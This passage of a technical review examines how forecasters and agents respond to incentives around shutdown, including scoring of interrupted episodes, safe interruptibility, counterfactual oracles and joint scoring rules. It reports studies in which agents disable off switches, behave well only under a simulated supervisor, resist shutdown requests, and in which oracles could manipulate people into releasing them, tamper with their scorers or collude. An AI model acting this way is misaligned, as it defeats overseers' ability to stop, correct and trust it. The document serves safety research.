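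Sometimes developers can observe only part of the outcome. Medical statisticians have this problem when a study ends before some patients have had the event it was tracking. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) converts a forecast of when the event will happen into a forecast of what the study could have observed, then scores the converted forecast. In the factory example, if observation ended on Wednesday without an accident, the logarithmic score would use the probability that the forecaster gave to no accident by Wednesday. The paper proves that this method is proper if the time when observation ends is independent of the time of the event, given what is known about each case. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies the simpler case in which observation always ends at a fixed time.

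Neither result would protect against a forecaster that could end observation. If an alarming forecast made the operators stop observing within the hour, the forecaster would be scored on whether an accident had happened in that hour, which is much easier to predict than whether one would happen over the whole week.

### Paying the honest expected score

If the outcome will never be known, another solution is to set *c* equal to S(q, q), the expected score of an honest forecast. The proof takes one line. Because the rule is proper, S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), so

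(1 − m(p)) S(p, q) + m(p) S(q, q) ≤ S(q, q)

An honest report achieves this maximum whatever its chance of interruption. If the rule is strictly proper and no report makes interruption certain, every dishonest report has a lower expected score. In the accident example, an interrupted episode receives a score of 0.79. An honest report then has an expected score of 0.79, while a forecast of 50% has 0.754. A dishonest report that made interruption certain would tie with the honest one.

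However, the developer has to know *q* to set the payment, and *q* is what the forecaster was built to estimate. No single payment works for every question. A payment of 0.79 is right when the risk is 70% or 30%, but when the risk is 50%, an honest forecast has an expected score of only 0.75. The forecaster could then raise its expected score from 0.754 to 0.786 by reporting 51%, which would probably get it stopped.

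Calculating the score for an interrupted episode from the forecaster's own report is worse, because it rewards false certainty. If the risk of an accident were 70%, a forecaster that claimed the accident was certain would score a full point whenever the operators interrupted the episode, giving it an expected score of 0.97.

A separate model could estimate the payment, and small errors would do limited damage. At a 70% risk, an honest forecast scores better than a forecast of 50% as long as the payment is above 0.745. But the estimating model would have to learn from completed episodes, which are rare for the questions where honest answers lead to shutdown.

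Armstrong and O'Rourke's "corrective rewards" serve the same purpose for agents. When operators change an agent's reward function, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the future reward it would have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. They prove that before the change the agent acts as if it were going to keep its old reward. However, they warn that this arrangement is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a similar idea for learning, which is to update the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

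### Sums over many episodes

If training rewards the total score over many questions and an interruption ends the forecaster's operation for good, the forecaster also loses whatever it would have scored later. Let V be the expected total from later questions. The expected total is now

(1 − m(p)) (S(p, q) + V) + m(p) c

and an interruption costs S(p, q) + V − c. With enough questions left, V can be much larger than any single score, so even a slight influence on shutdown matters.

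Suppose a predictor's score on each question is one minus the squared error, and an interruption scores zero. The chance of shutdown rises in proportion to the forecast, from zero at 0% to 1% at 100%, and the real risk is 70%. If a hundred later questions would score an average of 0.79, for a total of 79 points, the best forecast is about 30%. If the score is minus the squared error instead, the same questions are worth −21 points and the best forecast is about 81%. The two scores differ only by a constant, which rewards the predictor for each question it answers when shutdown is possible.

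Scoring the interrupted answer anyway no longer solves the problem, because the forecaster still loses V. The developers would have to give it a score of S(q, q) + V, and estimating V requires predicting its whole future record. If training instead gives each answer credit only for its own score, V drops out.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes three theorems by Thornley showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to cause their shutdown button to be pressed, or to prevent it, even when they must give up something else they value. Being patient and discriminating between options makes agents more useful, but it can also strengthen this incentive.

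*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews an argument that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is usually modeled as a state the agent can't leave, which removes all its other options. But developers don't pick scoring rules at random, so a claim about most reward functions may not hold for a particular scoring rule. A predictor that minimizes its total loss, with no loss after shutdown, is an exception because its reward function favors being switched off.

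### Reward range and death in universal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the same dependence on the sign of the reward in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment and plans to maximize its reward, but that no computer could run. The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that the agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

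An agent that knows its environment assigns a value of zero to certain death. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, some other action is worth more, so the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, every way of surviving is worth less than zero, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

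Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. A forecaster trained on total loss would have a milder version of this incentive, and the accident example shows how the forecaster could act on it by raising a false alarm.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learning agent, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, because it never observes its own death. Similarly, a predictor trained only on completed episodes never sees an interrupted one, so it may be unable to learn which answers lead to interruption.

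Later work disputes the interpretation of missing probability as death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes treating it as ignorance about what comes next, which would remove the automatic reward of zero. Ebtekar and Cohen keep zero as a default for simplicity, but expect their results to hold for other values too. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 while believing that a large loss is possible. This range of rewards makes the agent cautious, because after a long run of high rewards it has little to gain and much to lose from an unfamiliar plan. When its expected future reward falls below a threshold, the design hands control to a trusted mentor, whether or not the agent would choose to give it up.

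### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning algorithms that interruptions would not bias. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

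"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override that makes the agent follow another policy, not as part of the environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. So that the agent can explore, some presses of the stop button must fail to interrupt it at first, and the probability that a press works must approach one gradually.

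Q-learning meets this definition. It values an action by adding the reward to the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent was allowed to take it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action actually taken, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In one example, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with frequent ones, so Sarsa learns a policy worth 1.8 that never leads to an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove a weaker version of the result for a theoretical agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

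In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to any situation where an agent carries out a different action from the one it chose. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an evolutionary search in small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random.

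| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa using its own next choice | No | Yes |
| Sarsa using the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | No |

The algorithms that ignored the off switch also ignored the effects of the whisky, because they planned as if nothing would alter their later actions. The evolutionary search maximized the reward it actually received, so it avoided both the off switch and the effects of the whisky.

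In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent and aborted the real task if the simulated version exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolutionary search produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced an agent that tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught it. This agent received less reward, but its designers could see what was wrong.

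These results only partly apply to predictors. A forecaster that answers a single question has no next action, so Q-learning estimates the average score that training records for each report. If training records zero for interrupted episodes, Q-learning will estimate a higher average score for a forecast of 50% than for the honest 70% in the accident example.

The results are more useful when a forecaster answers many questions and training rewards the total. If training treats an interruption as an override of Tuesday's answer, Q-learning values Monday's forecast as if the forecaster could still answer on Tuesday. If training instead treats shutdown as a new state of the world, Q-learning teaches the forecaster to avoid or seek it like any other state. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the designer's choice of how to model interruptions.

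Selection between versions of a network can favor avoiding shutdown, regardless of the score training records for interrupted episodes. If engineers discard every version they have had to shut down, the remaining versions will tend to be those whose answers didn't lead to shutdown.

### Proposals for agents that accept shutdown

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more than unbiased learning. It says operators should be able to halt, redirect or roll back AI agents whenever they need to, using controls that the agents can't interfere with. It also advises developers to put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning. That would keep a forecaster from disabling its off switch, but its answers could still affect whether someone uses the switch.

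*ShutdownMod* (2026) directly tests whether language-model agents comply with shutdown requests by inserting the requests into recorded tasks, using six scenarios that resemble real interruptions. Agents' stated reasons for not complying included finishing the task and doubting that the request was authorized. These agents had tasks to complete, so the results are limited evidence about a system that only reports probabilities.

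One proposed remedy is to give shutdown priority over every other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in all the environments it considers. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. A predictor does not need these ordered rewards if its interrupted answers can still be scored and each answer gets credit only for its own score, because it then has no incentive to avoid or seek shutdown.

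Another approach trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded agents in grid worlds for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had and for making long and short runs equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

If a predictor can influence shutdown only through its answers, this form of neutrality would conflict with honesty. In the accident example, the forecaster would have to give a risk above 50% half the time, whatever the real risk, to make interruption and completion equally likely.

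## Counterfactual oracles, which are scored only on answers nobody reads

A newspaper could stop its forecaster from influencing bank runs by letting nobody read the forecasts, but then the forecasts would be useless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle to avoid this problem. People read most of its answers, but training scores only the few that nobody reads.

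The design is judged under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from their control, and release would normally earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that chose its answers for their reward would always give an answer that led to its release, unless the design removed the reward for doing so.

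### How the design works

The procedure for each question has four steps:

1. The oracle gives an answer, *o*, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw determines whether the system hides the answer for good. This is the erasure event, E, and it has a small probability, such as 1%.
3. If E does not occur, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
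4. If E occurs, people never read the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, F, to appear in a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle with a proper score, S(F, o).

Write I_E for a number that is one if E occurs and zero otherwise. The reward is I_E × S(F, o), and its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle can't affect P(E), so its best answer is the one that maximizes the second factor. If the score is minus the squared error, that factor is

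E[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

The variance measures how uncertain the outcome is when nobody has read the answer. Because nobody has read it, the answer can't change the variance or the average outcome, E[F | E]. The oracle can reduce only the last term, which it does by reporting o = E[F | E]. For a yes-or-no question, with F equal to 1 or 0, this is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

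Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 20% chance of a run if no forecast appears. The counterfactual oracle reports 20%, even though publishing that number would lower the chance to 15.8% if depositors react as in the earlier example. Publishing a forecast of 100% would make the run far more predictable, but the oracle would get no reward for that. Nor would it get any reward for an answer that persuaded people to release the oracle, because they would read the answer only after the episode had ended with a reward of zero.

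One erasure event can cover any number of questions, with a reward equal to the sum of their scores. The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability, but this requires a different proper score. With minus the squared error, the oracle could get the best possible score by naming an outcome that was sure not to happen and giving it a probability of zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula includes the score 2Fo − o², where o is the stated probability and F is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. This equals minus the squared error plus F². An honest forecaster expects to earn o², so naming an outcome with a 50% chance earns 0.25 on average, while naming one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

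### Two modes and their diagrams

In their paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues present a separate causal influence diagram for each result of the random draw. They call the two cases read mode and reward mode.

| Arrow | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to world | Yes | No |
| Answer to reward | No | Yes |
| World to reward | No | Yes |

In read mode, the oracle's answer can change the world, but the reward is always zero, so the oracle would gain nothing by changing it. In reward mode, the oracle would gain from controlling the outcome, but it can't do so through its answer because nobody reads it. Neither mode's diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the world.

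A second diagram, in the paper on safety frameworks by Everitt and colleagues, combines the two cases by including two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy in which they don't read it. This diagram describes what the oracle optimizes, while the random erasures are a practical way to train it.

### An experiment with 26 companies

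Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the system erased the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If it published the forecast, each company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the published forecast was 6.

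The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased, and its error on those fell to zero. At that point, every company whose forecast was published made 1.3 times that forecast. If all the companies came up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts would be about 19.

The experiment confirms that a network can learn the counterfactual answer while its published answers are changing the results. It does not test safety, because the network's only input was which company the question was about, and it could not plan to influence investors. The profits also had no randomness, so a forecaster scored on published results would have had no uncertainty to reduce. For the company on course for a profit of 6, that forecaster's best answer would have been 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when published. The experiment can therefore distinguish counterfactual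 forecasts from self-confirming ones, but it can't show whether a forecast is honest.

### Forecasting a world without the forecast

A commenter in the online discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that published answers could be arbitrarily wrong, depending on how many people read them and how strongly they react. Another commenter hoped that these accidental effects would be small, since the oracle doesn't search for self-confirming forecasts. But they were not small in the company experiment, where the published profits were 30% above the forecasts.

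For warnings, however, the world without the forecast is often the one that matters. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that will prove wrong because someone acted on them. A factory manager, for example, needs to know how likely an accident is if nobody intervenes.

In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) adds that a counterfactual forecast is easier to interpret because its meaning doesn't depend on its own effects. He also shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that predicts the next observation in a sequence can receive a special message whenever an erasure occurs, and then always predict as if it had just received that message. The difference between this forecast and the one it would make without the message estimates how much publication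 would change the outcome. In the company example, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5.

The design fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle is then predicting what happens after people read the second one's forecast. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, their erasures are rare and independent, and investors react to whichever forecast appears. When one newspaper erases its forecast of the company's profit, the other has almost always published one. Each oracle therefore learns to forecast about 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast, and both end up close to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid. A newspaper with two oracles can prevent this by using one random draw to decide both erasures, but rival newspapers would have to coordinate.

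### Questions that can be scored without readers

The automatic system needs an outcome to compare with the erased answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is erased unread. Someone must therefore be willing to act without the oracle's advice in a small share of cases, and a machine must be able to measure the result.

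Within these limits, an oracle could still save people a lot of work. Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best ideas for counterfactual oracles were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult job themselves. For example, a newspaper could ask for the report that its staff would write after a month's investigation. If the oracle's answer were erased, the staff would spend the month writing the report, and a program would compare the two versions to score the oracle. Otherwise, the newspaper would have its report at once.

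The oracle also learns slowly when erasures are rare. If the newspaper erases 1% of the answers and the oracle needs 10,000 scores to learn a subject, people have to ask it a million questions. Erasing more answers would speed up the learning but leave people with fewer forecasts to read. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter feared that the many rewards of zero would mislead the oracle so badly that it never learned anything. The zeros shouldn't change which answer earns the most on average, but they do add noise. Another commenter suggested skipping the training update whenever people read the answer, as the company experiment did. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

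Holtman's version needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of the world, changes the model so that people always see a blank screen, and finds the answer that would score best in the changed model. It then displays that answer in the real world. But the oracle has no data on what people do after seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen. On this view, a real erasure is an experiment that supplies the missing data.

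### The incentive over the erasure event

The design assumes that the oracle can't affect whether its answer is erased. If it could, the sign of its score would matter, as it does for interruptions scored as zero. Minus the squared error is never positive, so the oracle would score better if people read its answer. With the score 2Fo − o², an honest oracle has an expected score of o², so it would score better if the answer were erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the difference between the two scores, F², doesn't affect the best answer, because the oracle can't influence F after an erasure. The difference does affect whether the oracle would score better with its answer read or erased.

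An oracle could gain this kind of influence through a well-meant change to the system. Suppose the newspaper erases 10% of forecasts at random, but an editor decides that staff must always see forecasts above 50% because they might be urgent. The table shows the expected rewards for two banks.

| Chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast | Forecast | Chance of erasure | Expected reward, minus squared error | Expected reward, 2Fo − o² |
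|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% (honest) | 10% | −0.021 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 51% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | −0.025 | 0.045 |

If the score is minus the squared error, the oracle does best by reporting more than 50% for both banks, and any number above 50% works equally well. With the other score, it never reports more than 50%, so it never warns that a run is likely.

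In their paper on indifference, Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. They illustrate the problem with riggable events using a concert robot whose job is first to give wristbands to people old enough to drink and later to serve at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses a point if it asks for identification or if one of the venue's rare checks finds a mistake. The wristbands are supposed to control the robot's reward, but the robot decides who gets them, so it does best by giving one to everyone. This earns it an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

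The oracle must also be unable to predict which answers will be erased. If it could predict that people would read an answer, the score would give it no reason to be accurate, because its reward would be zero whatever it said. Paul Christiano deals with this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* by making the random choice after the system has answered, in a way the system can't predict. He doubts that developers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. An ordinary one might still be a weak point if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

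### Supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in standard machine learning terms. Erasing an answer means selecting that episode for training. The network keeps learning while in use, from randomly selected episodes whose outcomes its answers could not have affected.

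Christiano had proposed the same arrangement for systems that learn from human judgments. Developers usually train a system on data they have already collected, so it can fail when the world changes or when patterns in the data don't hold elsewhere. If they instead score a random sample of the questions people ask, the scored questions can't differ systematically from the others, so a system that behaves well on the sample should behave well on the rest. Training could still miss rare failures. If an oracle gave a manipulative answer to one question in 10,000, and 1% of answers were erased for training, training would include such an answer only about once in a million questions.

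Erasure is useful even with supervised learning, which already ignores the effect of a forecast on its outcome. A network trained this way on profits that followed published forecasts would still settle on the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 for the company on course for 6. A network trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of published forecasts could also learn to make them more predictable. Erasure prevents both problems, whatever the training method, because the answer can't affect the outcome used to score it.

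Wei Dai still thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the design safe, because several problems remain. For example, an oracle might predict that a hostile group will take over the source of the recorded outcomes, and give whatever answer that group will reward. The network might also learn some objective other than a good score on the current question.

In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Wei Dai replied that the machine could be very simple, keeping the answer in memory until the outcome arrived from an independent source and then calculating the distance between them. Christiano added that gradient descent would not favor tampering, so the danger would come from a network that had learned such a goal on its own. Wei Dai then conceded that the problem was harder than it had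 seemed, because a safe network would have to be "a rather unnatural kind of agent" that minimizes its loss while acting as if it could not influence the recorded outcome, even if it discovered a way to do so.

A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* added that people can't check for tampering if they have agreed not to look at erased answers. Another described a version in which people wait only until the episode ends, which would let them inspect the answers afterwards. That might reveal an attempt to tamper with the score, but too late to prevent it.

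### Low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no, and a one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

People act on the answer before the oracle receives its reward, so they can ask about things that are hard to define in advance. For instance, to find out which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have turned out.

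Limiting the forecaster to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones. If the newspaper's forecaster could announce only "run" or "no run", and depositors reacted as they do to forecasts of 100% and 0%, it would still announce a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Several such oracles could also collude, like the predictors in the earlier example whose short answers together describe a harmful design. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten bits. The designers can safely get half of the answer from each of two oracles only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

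### Path-specific objectives

Erasure stops an answer from affecting its own score through the people who read it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach to agents that take many actions. The designers mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and that deliberate influence could easily harm it. Training then rewards each action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. It calculates these effects using the values that the delicate part would have had under some default action.

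For the newspaper's forecaster, the delicate part would be the depositors' behavior, and the default would be to publish nothing. If the chance of a run without a published forecast is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of S(p, q), however depositors actually react. This expected score is the counterfactual oracle's objective.

Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world, here the person's position,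 but has no incentive to cause them.

They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate. Those interests changed less than under ordinary population-based training, with little loss of accuracy. But even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Bank depositors may not be stable, since even an honest forecast can frighten them.

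The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues say that when an agent acts over several steps, designers generally can't learn this from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions. When a counterfactual oracle answers a single question, designers can find out by erasing the answer and waiting to see what happens.

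## Scoring rules designed for forecasts that affect outcomes

A counterfactual oracle withholds some forecasts from people, and the ones they do read describe what would happen if nobody saw them. A newspaper might prefer a rule that keeps every published forecast honest. For yes-or-no questions, a very steep scoring curve comes close to this, but it penalizes errors very unevenly. Other proposals change the question, compare the forecaster with a rival, or reward it for something besides accuracy.

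### A forecast for each response

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. Its loss is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger care that saves most of these patients, but its loss would be more than 0.41.

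The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each way it might respond. Boeken and colleagues call these conditional forecasts, and compare them to climate projections that give future temperatures under several pollution scenarios. The correct forecasts are 90% without extra care and 20% with it, whatever the forecaster says.

This works only if the response separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once the response is known, the forecast does not change the outcome's probability. Separation would fail if relatives read the forecast and asked doctors to stop treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that separation is necessary and sufficient for a designer who knows only the causal graph to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

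The correct forecast may still not score best. Suppose the hospital chooses whichever option has the lower forecast risk. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides extra care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds that care, so the false forecast is never tested. Only the accurate forecast of 90% without extra care is scored, and its expected loss is 0.09. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.

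Boeken and colleagues extend the problem to readers who may respond to forecasts in any way. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one plan and a 10% chance under another, and the reader adopts the more predictable plan only if the forecast for it is exactly 20%. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, while one who falsely reports 20% has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Here the forecaster gains by lying about the plan the reader adopts. Their impossibility theorem covers every ordinary proper rule under which some wrong forecast of a predictable outcome scores better than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one, as happens with the Brier and logarithmic scores. This reader is contrived, but the theorem means that a remedy must either assume something about how readers choose or use information that an ordinary score leaves out.

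### Joint scoring rules

Hudson's remedy uses several predictors that answer the same questions. After the hospital has acted, each predictor receives its own score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, q)

Here *n* is the number of predictors, the sum runs over all of them except *i*, and *q* is the true distribution under the chosen option. The function *s* is any strictly proper score that treats outcomes alike. The predictors' scores always add up to zero. If the hospital chooses a more predictable option, *s* rises by the same amount for every honest predictor, and these gains cancel.

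In the main version, when predictors disagree, the hospital judges each option by the most favorable forecast that any predictor gave for it. Suppose two predictors both give the earlier false forecast, so that the hospital withholds extra care and each has an expected score of zero. If one switches to the honest 20% for extra care, the hospital provides it. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.7225, so its expected score rises to 0.5625. A predictor could also get the hospital to withhold extra care by falsely putting the risk without it at 10%, but its expected score against an honest rival would then be −0.64.

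The theorem requires at least two predictors, all of which know the true probabilities. If they all report honestly, none can gain by changing only its own answers, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and the predictors are honest about that option.

The proof relies on honest predictors never expecting to score below zero, whichever option the decision maker takes. Because the scores add up to zero, every predictor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If overly optimistic forecasts made a bad option look best, some predictor could correct its own forecast for that option without changing the decision, since only the most favorable forecast counts. If overly pessimistic forecasts made the best option look worse than it is, some predictor could tell the truth and get it chosen. Either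 change would give that predictor a positive expected score, so neither situation is an equilibrium.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule offers this guarantee, so training is unlikely to provide it by accident. The guarantee is weaker for options that the decision maker rejects, where honesty neither raises nor lowers the predictor's score. If the decision maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options, honesty becomes strictly better for each of those, and the decision maker never has to try a terrible one.

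A forecast can also influence anything the options don't specify. For example, a diner who asks only about restaurants might order a cheap, predictable dish because the forecast said they wouldn't enjoy their meal. More detailed options reduce this influence but require more forecasts. Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half is better, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options.

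Hudson tested joint scoring in an environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with good forecasts. Training included the effect of the forecasts on this choice, so a model could raise its score by influencing it. Models scored individually became the most accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. These results show that gradient training can produce honest forecasts in a small problem, though the models had no way to coordinate or plan.

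### Unequal knowledge and collusion

A better-informed predictor can gain by steering the decision maker toward the option where its advantage over a rival is largest. Suppose the true risk of death is 20% with surgery and 30% with drugs, but a poorly informed predictor forecasts 35% and 60%. If a well-informed predictor reports the true risks, the hospital chooses surgery and the predictor earns 0.15² = 0.0225. If it instead reports a 40% risk for surgery and the true risk for drugs, the lowest forecasts are 35% for surgery and 30% for drugs. The hospital then chooses drugs, and the well-informed predictor earns 0.3² = 0.09.

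Hudson is less concerned when both forecasts come from the same model. In one version of the experiment, randomly switching off parts of the network made the two forecasts differ slightly, but this did not lead to dishonesty. Training this way even removed learned manipulation faster than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision. However, if a copy predicts that the other copy will give exactly the same answer, it will also predict a score of zero for any answer it gives. It has an incentive to be honest only if it treats the other copy's answer as fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

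Collusion can't raise the predictors' combined score, and no group can gain at the expense of an honest predictor outside it, whose expected score is never below zero. But if two predictors agree to lie and both do so, lying doesn't lower their scores. In the hospital example, the first to break the agreement gains 0.5625. This gives predictors whose only goal is a high score a reason to break it, but predictors that have learned some other goal may not have one.

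Letting predictors cooperate can also keep them honest. When a decision maker averages the forecasts of three or more predictors, one honest predictor may be unable to get the best option chosen if the others have made it look bad. Hudson shows that if predictors can form groups, a group of all but one liar can get the best option chosen, which raises the group's scores and lowers the liar's.

### Scoring only the error

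Subtracting a rival's score also works for a single published forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes one forecaster's number, *p*, and a second forecaster sees it before giving a secret answer. The second forecaster's best answer is the resulting chance of a bank run, f(p), which gives an expected Brier loss of f(p)(1 − f(p)). The first forecaster's average score relative to this rival is −(p − f(p))², which depends only on the error in *p*. For the newspaper's bank, the honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all score zero, while the forecast of 100%, which had the highest quadratic score, now scores about −0.003.

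Boeken and colleagues remove the uncertainty term without a rival, by estimating the forecast's error, or divergence, from several outcomes. The estimate can be very noisy as long as it is right on average, because the forecaster's expected score depends only on the average. For the Brier score, take *n* similar cases that received the same response, and let *r* be the share in which the event happened. If the forecast was *p*, the estimated error is

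(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce. If the forecast is 20% for ten patients who receive extra care, and three die, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. Although a true squared error can't be negative, the estimates average to the true value over many such groups. The method needs at least two cases for each response that occurs, which is impractical for a run on a particular bank.

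Divergence scoring removes the reward for steering the hospital, but it doesn't penalize every lie. A forecaster that falsely claims a 95% risk with extra care has an expected error of zero, the same as an honest forecaster, because the hospital withholds the care and the forecast of the risk without it is correct.

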